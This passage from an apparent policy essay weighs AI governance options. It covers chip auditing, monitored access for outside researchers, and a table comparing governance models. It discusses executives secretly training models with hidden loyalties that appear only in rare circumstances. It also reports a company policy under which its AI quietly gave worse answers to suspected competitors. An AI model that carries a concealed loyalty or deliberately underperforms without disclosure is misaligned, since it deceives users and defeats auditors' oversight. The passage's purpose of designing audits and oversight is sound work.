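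A company that uses a model before selling it gains a larger advantage when AI improves faster. Suppose the law allowed a month between a company's first internal use of a model and its sale. At the end of that month, the company's systems would be about 6 percent more capable than its customers' if capability doubled every year, and twice as capable if it doubled every month. The company could also run far more copies than any customer could afford.

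To enforce the rule, inspectors would have to know which models were running in the company's data centres. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The method reveals only whether a chip is busy, which protects trade secrets but also means it can't identify the model. Inspectors would also need the company's computing records and protected ways for staff to report cheating.

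Training models to obey the law would cost much less money. The harder part is preventing a chief executive from secretly giving them a different loyalty. A company could require several people to approve each change to the training data, and could keep records for an outside auditor. The auditor would have to check how the company trained the model, because ordinary tests of the finished model might miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances.

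A law-abiding AI would refuse to help its developer overthrow the government. It would protect much less against a government that could change the law. Developers would also have to decide whose law applies when a user in one country asks for something that is legal there but illegal in America.

### Access for outside researchers

Konwinski complains that universities, whose research made modern AI possible, can hardly use the most advanced systems. Daniel Kokotajlo's plan to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to internal models would address this without making companies publish their weights.

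The leading companies could afford it. If each researcher ran ten tasks a day, 250 days a year, at the $26.54 per task that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cost in independent tests, the total would be about $660 million a year, or about 1 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue. But the researchers would use scarce chips, and some might leak what they learned or help a rival copy the model.

Auditors would also need to know that they were testing the model the company actually uses. Konwinski recalls that Anthropic adopted a policy in 2026 under which its AI could give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI, without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. A company could treat safety researchers the same way, so auditors would have to put the same questions to the model they were given and the company's internal model, then compare the answers.

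Existing disclosure laws would help only a little. A California state office receives summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, but independent scientists don't get a model to test.

### The alternatives compared

| | Who controls it | What stays secret | Who gets the income | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goertzel's network** | Participants, perhaps mainly the richest | Little | People who supply computing or own tokens | Mistakes are easier to see but harder to stop |
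| **Research commons** | Funders and member institutions | Perhaps the weights of dangerous models | Little income to share | More people look for mistakes; misuse depends on what it releases |
| **Half-public ownership** | Company boards and a federal commission | Probably most methods | Americans and private shareholders | The public can block reckless plans but loses money if it does |
| **Single national project** | The US government | Most methods and weights | Depends on the government | Less racing at home, perhaps more with China |
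| **Allied partnership** | Mainly the US government | Most methods and weights | Companies and member countries | Less racing if allies and companies stay in |
| **Intelsat for AI** | The US, with limits from other founders | Model weights | Investors, and 10% for countries that follow the rules | More time to pause, but one project to fail |
| **Cotra's rules and outside access** | Companies, with auditors | Methods and weights, but fewer capabilities | Mainly companies' shareholders | Fewer hidden leads, but more chances for misuse |
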